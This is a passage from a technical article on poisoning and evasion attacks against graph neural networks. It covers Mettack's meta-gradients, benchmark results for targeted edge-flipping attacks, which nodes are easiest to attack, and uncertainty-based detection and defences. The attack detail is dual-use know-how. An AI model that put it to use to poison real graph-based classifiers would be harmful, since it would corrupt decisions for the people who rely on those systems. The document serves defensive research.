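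$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA_{uv}}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA_{uv}}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA_{uv}}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

The random starting weights don't depend on the graph, so the derivative starts at zero and builds up during training. The result is called a meta-gradient. Researchers normally use meta-gradients to tune settings such as the learning rate, but Mettack treats the graph as a setting and tunes it to make the model worse.

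Mettack takes a lot of computation. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means about 399 flips, and each one requires another 100 steps of training. It also computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, which limits it to graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

### How much damage Mettack does

The effect through training turns out to matter far more than the direct one. These are Zügner and Günnemann's error rates for a GCN trained on poisoned versions of Cora-ML, where the clean graph gives 16.6%:

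| Attack | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 16.6% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Gradient with fixed weights | 16.6% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| Mettack | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |

The attack in the middle row uses only the direct term and does less damage than DICE. At the 5% budget, Mettack's 399 changes caused the GCN to misclassify about 200 more papers, or about one for every two changes. In the plain-average example, flipping one paper with two true neighbours took four false edges. At the 1% budget, the increase in misclassified papers is no larger than the measurement uncertainty.

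About 81% of Mettack's changes on Cora-ML were additions, mostly between papers on different topics, and DICE's rule would have allowed 87% of all its changes. Yet at the 10% budget Mettack raised the error rate six times as much as DICE did, so the harm depends heavily on which pairs from different classes the attacker links. Zügner and Günnemann found only slight tendencies to pick papers with few neighbours and papers that were far apart in the graph, so a defender can't identify the harmful edges from degrees or distances alone. They left open what makes these edges so destructive.

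Stronger attacks than Mettack are possible. When Zügner and Günnemann shortened the stand-in's training from 100 steps to 10, the error rate at the 5% budget on Cora-ML rose from 24.5% to 29.7%, although on Citeseer it fell from 34.6% to 29.9%. They also let Mettack change words as well as edges on Citeseer, with the same total number of changes. The error rate fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.2%, whereas a perfect attack would do at least as much harm with more options. Mettack's scores are only estimates, so a model that withstands it could still fail against a different set of edge changes within the same budget.

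The poisoned graphs also harmed some models that Mettack wasn't designed to attack. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks through the graph, without using features or message passing. On the network of political blogs, changing 5% of the edges raised the error rate of a classifier trained on DeepWalk's vectors from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes. Changing 5% of the edges in Citeseer had no effect on DeepWalk.

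The harm also depends on how much of the graph the attacker can see. In one test, the attacker saw only a part containing 30% of the nodes. With a 10% budget, the attack still raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, but on Citeseer the error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends the meta-gradient method to models that predict missing edges, and Meta-PGD combines meta-gradients with PGD's fractional edges.

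### Flipping labels and adding nodes

The same approach works for labels. The attacker differentiates the trained model's loss with respect to the training labels and flips the most damaging ones. Changing a few labels can do a lot of harm because there are so few to begin with. In the usual Cora set-up, flipping 14 labels corrupts 10% of the topic information the model is trained on.

An attacker who injects fake nodes chooses their features as well as their edges, so he can write a paper with misleading words instead of searching the graph for one.

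### Testing the targeted attacks again

Researchers have usually chosen their own conditions for testing new attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Ngo and colleagues reran the best-known targeted attacks under the same conditions, which took 453,461 training runs. They tested FGA, Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack on four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones. SGA saves time by looking only at the part of the graph around the target, and GOttack considers only nodes that occupy certain positions in small patterns of edges.

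Ngo and colleagues made five random splits of each smaller graph, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned every victim model separately on each split, always on clean data, and tried up to 4,374 combinations of settings for a single model. This tuning took up more than three-quarters of the training runs. A real attacker would face a tuned model, but many earlier experiments used fixed settings.

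They then trained each victim three times per split and chose 50 test nodes that it classified correctly. Ten had the most neighbours, ten the fewest, ten the largest margins, ten the smallest, and ten were chosen at random. For each target, they changed the graph and checked the trained model's prediction (evasion), then retrained the model on the changed graph and checked again (poisoning). They restored the graph before attacking the next target. Each error rate below therefore summarises 750 separate attacks.

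They also included a naive attack, L1D-RND, which uses no labels, gradients or stand-in model. It adds or deletes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and deletes the edge to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest feature values.

These are the shares of targets that the retrained models misclassified after a single changed edge:

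| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 15.47% | 6.93% | 9.73% | 6.53% |
| FGA | 30.00% | 7.47% | 35.33% | 4.80% |
| Nettack | 33.47% | 7.47% | 34.13% | 4.40% |
| PGD | 31.73% | 6.93% | 33.60% | 4.27% |
| PR-BCD | 32.80% | 8.93% | 29.60% | 5.60% |
| SGA | 29.33% | 9.60% | 34.13% | 4.93% |
| GOttack | 33.33% | 10.27% | 35.60% | 4.93% |

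GNNGuard is a defence that gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Nettack fooled the GCN 251 times out of 750 and GNNGuard 56 times.

The six optimised attacks are hard to tell apart at this budget. On Cora, their results against the GCN are within about four points of one another, while each result varies by about four to seven points between runs. With two to five changed edges, Nettack did the most damage in 36 of the 48 evasion comparisons on the citation networks. Further edges soon add little damage, though. When Nettack poisons the GCN on Cora, the error rises from 33.5% with one changed edge to 51.9% with two, but only from 62.1% with four to 63.1% with five.

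### Why poisoning adds so little here

When Nettack changed one edge, the average error across the three citation networks and four undefended models was 27.76% in evasion and 32.48% in poisoning. The difference is 4.72 percentage points, or a relative increase of 17%, though Ngo and colleagues call it a relative increase of 4.72%. On Pubmed, poisoning did slightly less damage than evasion, so the increase comes entirely from the other two networks.

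Mettack, by contrast, does nearly all its damage through training. The difference makes sense because one edge among thousands can hardly change what a model learns. A targeted attack mostly works by changing the neighbourhood that the model averages over when it classifies the target, and evasion attacks do this too.

Some of the increase may not come from the attack. A fifth of the targets are the nodes the model only just classified correctly, and it could get some of those wrong if it were retrained on the unchanged graph.

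Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion. That fits Nettack's averages over all budgets, which the defences cut from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning and from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion. It doesn't fit their results for single edges, where all nine defended models had a higher average error in poisoning than in evasion on both Cora and Citeseer.

### What the defended models gained

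The average over all seven attacks is a fairer measure of each defence than the result for Nettack alone. The figures below are again for poisoning with one edge. The first row is the average of Ngo and colleagues' results for the plain GCN.

| Model | What it does differently | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nothing (undefended) | 29.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| RobustGCN | Down-weights nodes with high variance | 30.2% | 27.2% | 31.2% |
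| NoisyGNN | Adds noise inside the network | 26.1% | 29.5% | 16.0% |
| ElasticGNN | Tolerates sharp differences across some edges | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.2% |
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes edges between nodes with few shared features | 24.0% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| GCORN | Constrains the weight matrices | 22.7% | 20.0% | Not finished |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data | 20.8% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
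| GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its main patterns | 20.5% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| RUNG | Down-weights edges between very different nodes | 18.8% | 19.0% | Not finished |
| GNNGuard | Down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

RobustGCN is the defence in this group that comes closest to using uncertainty. It represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbours whose distributions are wide. It did about as badly as the undefended GCN. This is only one method, and its variance may be a poor guide to which edges are false, but the result shows that a variance estimate isn't necessarily useful against an attacker.

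GNNGuard did best by a wide margin on these graphs. Its average error in evasion and poisoning combined rose to 17.6% with five changed edges, which was still lower than the error of most other defences with one changed edge.

The naive attack did the least damage overall against the undefended models on the citation networks. One likely reason is that it links targets to nodes with many neighbours, whose messages get small weights in a GCN. But it did the most damage of any attack in 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons against defended models, and in 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND. Ngo and colleagues suggest that these defences are designed for the kinds of changes that optimised attacks make, and generalise badly to cruder ones.

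The optimised attacks were also at a disadvantage because their edges were optimised against an undefended stand-in model. When such an attack does no better than L1D-RND against a defence, the reason may be that the attacker prepared for the wrong model. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around a particular defence's mechanism because, they argue, attackers in practice don't know which defence they face. They did run one attack, PR-BCD, directly against defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. GNNGuard's 7.47% on Cora therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know that GNNGuard is in use.

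### Which nodes are easy to attack

Papers with few neighbours are by far the easiest targets. Ngo and colleagues averaged the evasion results of three strong attacks over the four undefended models:

| Neighbours | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The overall decline is clear, although on Cora the rate climbs back to 47% at 12 neighbours. Attacks on features follow the same trend, succeeding against 95% of the targets with few neighbours and 12% of those with many.

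Earlier experiments mostly followed Nettack in targeting ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and twenty chosen at random, a sample that includes few well-connected nodes. Choosing some targets by their number of neighbours lowered the attacks' measured success by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on Pubmed. Tuning the victim models changed error rates by an average of 5.2 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between the best and worst optimised attacks on Cora. A new attack's lead of two or three points over an old one may therefore come from the choice of targets or victim models.

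Ngo and colleagues doubt that current attacks would work on real networks, because well-connected nodes resist them and nodes in real networks often have more neighbours than those in Cora. But their attacker can change at most five edges, however many neighbours the target has. Five changes are large relative to a neighbourhood of six but small relative to one of a hundred. The number of changes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours, so well-connected nodes would be less resistant to an attacker whose budget grew with the size of the neighbourhood. The recommendation to protect poorly connected nodes first holds whether the budget is fixed or grows.

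### Graphs where neighbours usually differ

Two of the benchmark's graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, consist of Wikipedia pages connected by links. They are heterophilous, meaning that connected nodes usually have different labels. The attacks rank very differently on these graphs than on the others. With one poisoned edge on Squirrel, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 70.3% of targets and FGA on 63.9%, but Nettack on only 2.8%. L1D-RND fooled it on 34.7% with one edge and 73.9% with three, the highest rate of any attack with three edges.

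These rates are surprisingly high for a graph whose pages have dozens of links each, since such nodes resisted attack well in the citation networks. The tuning may explain this. Ngo and colleagues let each GCN combine neighbours' messages by sum, mean or maximum, whichever worked best on clean data. With a sum or a maximum, one unusual neighbour can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

The defended models' low error rates on these graphs can be misleading. GNNGuard had an error rate of zero on Chameleon against every attack at every budget because it removed all the edges, since nearly every neighbour looked dissimilar. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model originally classified correctly, so a model that ignores the graph gets a perfect score however poor its overall accuracy is. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy and the accuracy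 of a feature-only model.

Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs. It kept the error rate to about 2% under most one-edge attacks, but only in evasion. In poisoning on Squirrel, its error rate ranged from 6.3% to 20.5%, depending on the attack.

### A larger graph

The benchmark's largest graph, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343 computer science papers, so its adjacency matrix has about 29 billion entries. FGA and PGD need to store all of them, which would take more than 100 gigabytes, but the graphics cards had only 44 gigabytes each. Nettack fitted into memory but took about 21 minutes to change one edge for one target. At that rate, attacking 50 targets at all five budgets would take more than 200 hours, which exceeds the 120-hour limit Ngo and colleagues had set.

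Only the PR-BCD, SGA and L1D-RND attacks finished on this graph. SGA needed about half a second per target and fooled a GCN on 36.7% of targets with one poisoned edge and on 58.7% with five. Large graphs can therefore still be vulnerable, even though most attacks can't handle them. The defended models didn't run on this graph, so it's unclear whether GNNGuard's advantage would hold at that size.

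### Do better node features help?

The benchmark includes only targeted attacks, so its results don't cover Mettack. Ma and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted attacks on GNNs whose node features come from language models. A language model turns a paper's whole text into a vector that captures more of its meaning than a record of which words it contains. Ma and colleagues combined eight ways of producing such vectors with three types of GNN, and compared the resulting 24 victim models with GNNs that used simple word-based features.

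In one experiment, Nettack changed up to five edges per target, and every target had more than ten neighbours. On Cora, changing five edges lowered the accuracy of a GCN with word-based features on these nodes from about 85% to 58%. The best of the language-model versions still reached 68%. Well-connected papers are therefore still vulnerable, although they do better than papers with one or two links.

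With Mettack, Ma and colleagues changed up to 20% of the edges. The table compares a GCN that used word-based features with one that used vectors from E5-Large, a language model with about 300 million parameters. The clean accuracies are calculated from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report.

| Graph | Words, clean | E5-Large, clean | Words, poisoned | E5-Large, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
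| Cora | 81.0% | 84.4% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Pubmed | 86.2% | 93.1% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Amazon products | 65.9% | 85.0% | 63.8% | 83.2% |
| Recent arXiv papers | 57.7% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 70.0% |

The language-model features give higher accuracy in every row, but much of the advantage preceded the attack. On the Amazon graph, where edges connect products that people buy together, the gap was 19.0 points on the clean graph and 19.5 on the poisoned one. On Cora, it grew from 3.4 points to 6.0. Better features make the model more accurate in general and somewhat less sensitive to false edges, perhaps because the model relies less on a paper's neighbours when the paper's own text already indicates its topic.

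A language model might also have seen Cora's papers and their topics during training. Ma and colleagues therefore included a graph of papers from 2023 or later, which most of the language models are unlikely to have seen. The advantage persisted on that graph.

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' study knew nothing about the victim models, so couldn't choose edges that would especially mislead a model with language-model features. But the attacker could also change the text, and they found that changing edges and text together did more damage than changing either alone.

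Mettack did much less harm here than in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments. Changing 20% of Cora's edges lowered the accuracy of the GCN with word-based features by 6.4 points, whereas changing 10% of Cora-ML's edges had lowered accuracy by 17.9 points in their experiments. The graphs, GCN settings and software all differ, so it is hard to say which explains the gap. If a defence keeps a GCN within a few points of its clean accuracy under "Mettack at 20%", the attack may simply have been weak. The accuracy that an undefended GCN lost in the same experiment shows how strong the attack was.

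## How can a model estimate which parts of its graph to distrust?

A defender doesn't know which edges are false, and Mettack's most harmful edges barely stand out by their position in the graph. But the defender can train a model on the graph and measure how uncertain its predictions are. Several defences do this and give uncertain nodes less influence, assuming that corrupted parts of a graph look uncertain. Whether that assumption holds depends on the attack and on the kind of uncertainty measured.

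### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even with more data. For example, a paper unlike anything in the training set has high epistemic uncertainty, while a paper equally about two topics has high aleatoric uncertainty.

Let $y$ be 1 if a paper belongs to a certain topic and 0 if it doesn't, and let $W$ be a set of weights that fits the training data. Many different sets fit about equally well. The law of total variance splits the variance of $y$ in two:

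$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb E[y\mid W]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose every set of weights gives the paper a probability of 0.5. The epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Now suppose half the sets give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

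Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty a false edge creates. The survey *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* (2022) treats attacks as a source of epistemic uncertainty and concludes that uncertainty estimates can detect them. *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts attacks as noise in the data, alongside errors in data collection.

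### Why entropy isn't enough

The most common measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy. For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

With three classes, a confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). An uncertain prediction of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has an entropy of 1.09 nats, close to the maximum of $\log 3\approx1.10$ for three equal probabilities.

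Entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. To separate them, one needs several predictions from different weights. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, give the standard formula:

$$\text{epistemic}=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb E_W[p]\big)}_{\text{entropy of the mean}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{mean entropy}}$$

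Three models might predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) for the same node. The mean gives each class a third, so its entropy is 1.10. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.39, and subtracting this from the entropy of the mean leaves 0.70 (using unrounded values) for the epistemic part. If all three models had predicted a third for each class, the entropy of the mean would also be 1.10, but the epistemic part would be zero.

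Shanthamallu and colleagues build a defence on what they call epistemic uncertainty, but they measure it as the entropy of the averaged prediction, without subtracting the mean entropy of the individual predictions. Their measure is therefore also high for papers that are merely ambiguous.

### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap way to get many predictions from one network:

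1. Train the GNN with dropout, which sets a random selection of its weights to zero at each training step.
2. Keep dropout on after training, and classify every node $T$ times with a fresh random selection each time.
3. Average the $T$ sets of class probabilities to get the final prediction.
4. Compute the spread of the $T$ predictions, either as a variance or with the entropy formula above.

Under some assumptions, the weights used in the $T$ passes are approximately random draws from the range of weights that fit the data. Feng and colleagues also apply dropout to whole nodes and edges, so some passes leave out a false edge.

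Edge dropout can reveal a poisoned neighbourhood but miss a more heavily poisoned one. In the plain-average example, four false neighbours flip the prediction for a paper with two true ones. If each edge survives a pass with probability 0.8, the prediction is wrong in 56% of passes, right in 12% and tied in the rest, and this disagreement is a useful warning that the prediction is unreliable. With eight false neighbours, the prediction is wrong in 99% of passes, so there is too little disagreement to give a warning.

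Dropout also fails to flag wrong predictions in regions where classes overlap, as Alarab and Prakoonwit (2023) point out in *Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks*. They got better uncertainty estimates on two real graphs by instead perturbing the inputs as an attacker would.

An ensemble replaces the $T$ passes with several separately trained networks, which takes more computation. The networks normally all learn from the same graph, so if poisoning has added false edges to it, they may agree on the same wrong answer. Meneghini and colleagues propose graph bootstrap ensembles, in which each network trains on a different resampled version of the graph. When they tested these ensembles on growing graphs, epistemic uncertainty shrank with more data, as it should, in a way that it did not for ordinary ensembles. That test did not use poisoned graphs.

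### Treating the graph as uncertain

Another approach is to treat the recorded graph $A$ as one noisy version of an unknown true graph $G$, and to average over the possibilities:

$$p(y\mid A,X)=\sum_{G}p(y\mid G,X)\;p(G\mid A,X)$$

There are too many possible graphs to sum over, so in practice the defender samples some. The defender also needs a model of how graphs arise to judge which $G$ are plausible. If papers in this model mostly cite others in their own community, false links between communities get a low probability, and so do genuine citations between them.

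Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) note in *Graph Posterior Network* that most methods of this kind don't directly quantify the uncertainty of a prediction. Researchers have mainly judged the methods by whether they improve accuracy.

### Networks that count evidence

Evidential networks need only one pass, in which they predict an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. Each class has a count that starts at 1 and grows with the evidence for that class. With three classes and no evidence, the counts are (1, 1, 1). With 99 pieces of evidence for every class, they are (100, 100, 100). Both give each class a probability of one third, but the model has no evidence in the first case and plenty of conflicting evidence in the second. The counts $\alpha$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities that becomes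 narrower as the counts grow.

Stadler and colleagues brought this idea to graphs with the Graph Posterior Network (GPN). A feature-only network turns each paper's words into a short vector, and GPN estimates how densely the training papers of each class surround that vector. A paper in a dense region gets a lot of evidence and an unusual paper gets little. GPN then spreads the evidence along edges:

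$$\alpha^{(v)}=1+\sum_{u}\Pi_{vu}\,\beta^{(u)}$$

$\beta^{(u)}$ is node $u$'s own evidence. $\Pi_{vu}$ is the weight of that evidence for node $v$, which is the share of time that a random walker who keeps returning to $v$ would spend at $u$.

A false neighbour is usually a real paper with ordinary words, so it adds plenty of evidence for the wrong topic. Suppose a node takes half its evidence from a paper with (100, 0, 0) and half from one with (0, 100, 0). The result is (51, 51, 1), which has the same total as if both papers had supported the same topic. GPN therefore treats the conflict as aleatoric uncertainty, and its epistemic uncertainty hardly changes. Stadler and colleagues intended this. When they changed edges at random, aleatoric uncertainty rose in every model they tested, while GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

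A variant called LOP-GPN mixes the neighbours' distributions instead of adding their counts. In the same example, half of the mixture lies near certainty in the first class and half near certainty in the second. By the entropy formula, the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.64 nats for LOP-GPN and 0.01 for GPN, although their averaged predictions are identical. The disagreement over which kind of uncertainty a false edge creates therefore comes partly from how the model combines evidence.

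*probly* (2026), a paper about a software toolkit, compares LOP-GPN with GPN on a small synthetic graph. All of LOP-GPN's errors fell in regions of high epistemic uncertainty near the boundaries between clusters. GPN spread its uncertainty more evenly, so its uncertainty was a worse guide to its errors. Meneghini and colleagues argue that in evidential models, the family that includes both methods, the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on settings the designer chooses and need not vanish as data accumulates.

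*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) derives uncertainty from the raw class scores $f_k$ of an ordinary GNN. The energy $E=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ is low when at least one score is high. The paper's method, GEBM, combines three energies: one ignores the edges, one averages the neighbours' energies, and one averages the neighbours' scores before computing the energy. The difference between the last two matters for false edges. Suppose two neighbours have scores (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). Each has an energy of about −5.0, so averaging the energies gives −5.0 and hides the conflict. Averaging the scores first gives (2.5, 2.5, 0), with an energy of about −3.2, so the node looks more uncertain.

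### Uncertainty spreads along edges

In a two-layer GCN on Cora, a single false edge alters the predictions for about ten papers, whereas one corrupted example in ordinary data makes one prediction doubtful.

A false edge can also leave the node it harms with higher uncertainty than the neighbour it connects to. For example, averaging the confident predictions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which each have an entropy of 0.39, gives a prediction with an entropy of 0.86. *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified GNN that a node's entropy after averaging can't fall below a weighted sum of its neighbours' entropies. It also reports a strong correlation on Cora between a node's entropy and the average entropy of its neighbours. High uncertainty at a node therefore shows that something nearby is ambiguous, but not which edge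 is responsible.

Han and colleagues also removed each node's most uncertain neighbours from graphs that another method had built from Cora and Citeseer, and a GCN's accuracy rose. Nobody had attacked these graphs, so accuracy may have risen just because ambiguous papers are uninformative neighbours. Removing them doesn't help against a false neighbour that is easy to classify.

Spreading evidence along edges can also hide a corrupted node. Stadler and colleagues replaced the words of randomly chosen Cora-ML papers with random ones and used AUC to measure how well GPN's epistemic uncertainty identified these papers. AUC is the probability that a corrupted node gets a higher uncertainty than a clean one, and guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 89% before GPN spread the evidence and 55% afterwards, because clean neighbours had supplied the missing evidence. The neighbours' evidence helps accuracy,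 but a defender should check the uncertainty both before and after spreading.

### Do attacked nodes look uncertain?

In the most direct test, *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to find attacked nodes in poisoned graphs. They measured disagreement among a node's neighbours, which is related to uncertainty but isn't the same as dropout variance or predictive entropy. An older method, Prox, compares the model's predicted class probabilities within a neighbourhood. The GNN's averaging makes neighbours look too similar, so their own method, DETECTA, partly undoes it before measuring how far the neighbours fall into two opposing groups.

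For the targeted attacks, they chose 40 nodes and allowed as many edge changes per node as it had neighbours. For DICE and Mettack, they changed 5% of all edges. These are the AUCs, using the version of DETECTA that did best against targeted attacks:

| Attack | Cora, Prox | Cora, DETECTA | Pubmed, Prox | Pubmed, DETECTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 83.8% | 95.4% | 83.9% | 92.7% |
| Nettack | 80.8% | 93.9% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
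| Nettack through other nodes | 64.1% | 66.2% | 54.7% | 65.1% |
| DICE | 64.2% | 74.9% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Mettack | 55.2% | 69.9% | 58.0% | 83.2% |

Direct attacks on single nodes are easy to detect, but Nettack is mostly undetectable when it changes only edges outside the target's own neighbourhood. Mettack is also hard to detect on Cora, although a second version of DETECTA reached 75.2% there and 91.4% on Pubmed. The figures for DICE and Mettack are low partly because Xu and colleagues counted every node with a changed neighbourhood as a victim, including nodes that the change didn't affect.

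Because attacked nodes are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 94% can flag far more clean nodes than attacked ones. Such a detector might flag 86% of attacked nodes and 14% of clean ones. In the version of Cora that Xu and colleagues used, which has 2,485 papers, it would flag 34 of the 40 attacked papers and about 340 clean ones, so only about one flagged paper in eleven would have been attacked. That many false positives may be acceptable for a defence that slightly reduces the influence of flagged nodes, but not for one that deletes them.

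*DeepInsight* (2021) uses structural attributes of the graph for detection, rather than uncertainty, and reports a detection accuracy above 0.75 for Nettack and around 0.9 for Mettack.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the uncertainty measures. They excluded the nodes with the fewest same-class neighbours from training, then tested whether each model's epistemic uncertainty distinguished them from other nodes. These nodes are genuine, but their neighbourhoods resemble those that DICE creates.

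| Source of the uncertainty | Cora-ML | Amazon Photo | Coauthor-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEBM | 76.7% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Ensemble of GCNs | 68.5% | 65.2% | 69.1% |
| Dropout on edges | 54.5% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPN | 51.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% |

Edge dropout did little better than guessing. The same model's aleatoric uncertainty did better, with an AUC of 70.8% on Cora-ML, so a defender who kept only the epistemic part would have discarded most of the signal. The test was also easier than poisoning in one respect, because the model hadn't trained on the odd nodes, as it would have in a poisoned graph.

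Meneghini and colleagues compared nine evidential models on Pubmed and found that the best type of uncertainty for detecting anomalies varied with the model and the kind of anomaly. When they replaced some nodes' features with random noise, the epistemic score of one model, S-BGCN-K, detected those nodes with an AUC of 100% for one kind of noise and 29% for another.

### Unusual nodes that are perfectly genuine

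Stadler and colleagues ranked the papers in Cora-ML, which nobody had tampered with, by their model's epistemic uncertainty. Of the 100 papers with the highest uncertainty, 78 were outside the graph's largest connected piece. When the researchers ignored the edges, the most uncertain papers had short or odd abstracts, some of which contained little more than a report number and a date.

A defence that trusts uncertain nodes less will therefore also suppress rare ones, such as little-studied proteins in a protein network. Xu and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of each graph, which removed many of the nodes most likely to cause false alarms, so their figures understate this problem.

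More careful measurement can't entirely solve this. A genuine paper with two citations in its own field and four in another has the same neighbourhood as the attacked paper in the edge-dropout example. Its prediction varies just as much when edges drop out, so we can't tell from the spread whether the four links are real.

### Poisoned nodes that look certain

An attacker can also make a model confident in a wrong prediction. In the example with eight neighbours added by the attacker, the false neighbours do this by outnumbering the true ones. A global attack can do it through training. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the models that fit the data disagree, and if the data is false, they can all make the same wrong prediction. Mettack does its damage through the learned weights, and every pass of Monte Carlo dropout starts from those weights, so the passes can all give the same wrong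 prediction.

Uncertainty estimates can mislead when features are corrupted. As Stadler and colleagues added noise to the features of more nodes, the models they compared with GPN became more certain while their accuracy fell. The energy score of an ordinary GCN had an AUC of 0.3% for noisy nodes in Cora-ML, which means that a corrupted paper almost always looked more certain than a clean one. Fuchsgruber and colleagues explain that networks of this type can produce arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from their training data. GEBM adds a penalty for distance, which raised the AUC from 26% to 86% in their version of the test. But a false edge to an ordinary paper doesn't create unusual features, so this penalty does little to detect it.

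An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimates. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited edges to raise or lower a GNN's confidence without changing its predicted labels.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the papers it classifies with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), as *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) notes. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

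$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model classifies 60 papers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then classifies another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. The average confidence (78%) is close to the overall accuracy (76%) only because the model's overconfidence about the first group and underconfidence about the second mostly cancel out.

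Calibration matters to a defence that turns uncertainty into weights, because a wrong scale gives nodes too much or too little influence. Shanthamallu and colleagues object that RobustGCN's variances are uncalibrated, which might help explain why it did no better than an undefended GCN in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. Existing methods for correcting a GNN's calibration, some of which spread confidence between connected nodes, assume an unaltered graph, as Dang and colleagues point out.

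A low expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't mean that a model can find attacked nodes. A model that is right 76% of the time and reports 76% confidence for every paper has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to separate attacked papers from clean ones. ECE is an average over all nodes, so an attack on a few of them may barely raise it. If 40 of 2,485 papers are wrong with complete confidence, they add at most about 0.016 to the ECE.

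## How do defences reduce the influence of uncertain nodes and edges?

A GCN's averaging weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has. Since 2019, researchers have built defences that multiply each weight by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows. The usual choice is $e^{-cU}$, which equals 1 when the uncertainty $U$ is zero and approaches zero as $U$ grows, without reaching it. In a citation graph, an unusual but genuine paper therefore loses only some of its influence.

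The methods differ in how they estimate uncertainty and in whether a message's weight depends on the sending node, the receiving node, or both. In the earlier example, a paper has two true neighbours and four false ones, and the plain average of −1/7 gives a wrong prediction. Down-weighting corrects that prediction only if it reduces the influence of the false neighbours more than that of the true neighbours and the paper's own words.

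### RGCN: every node becomes a distribution

Robust GCN (RGCN) is the method that Ngo and colleagues' benchmark lists as RobustGCN. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each node's vector with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j$ for every entry. Each layer averages the means and the variances separately:

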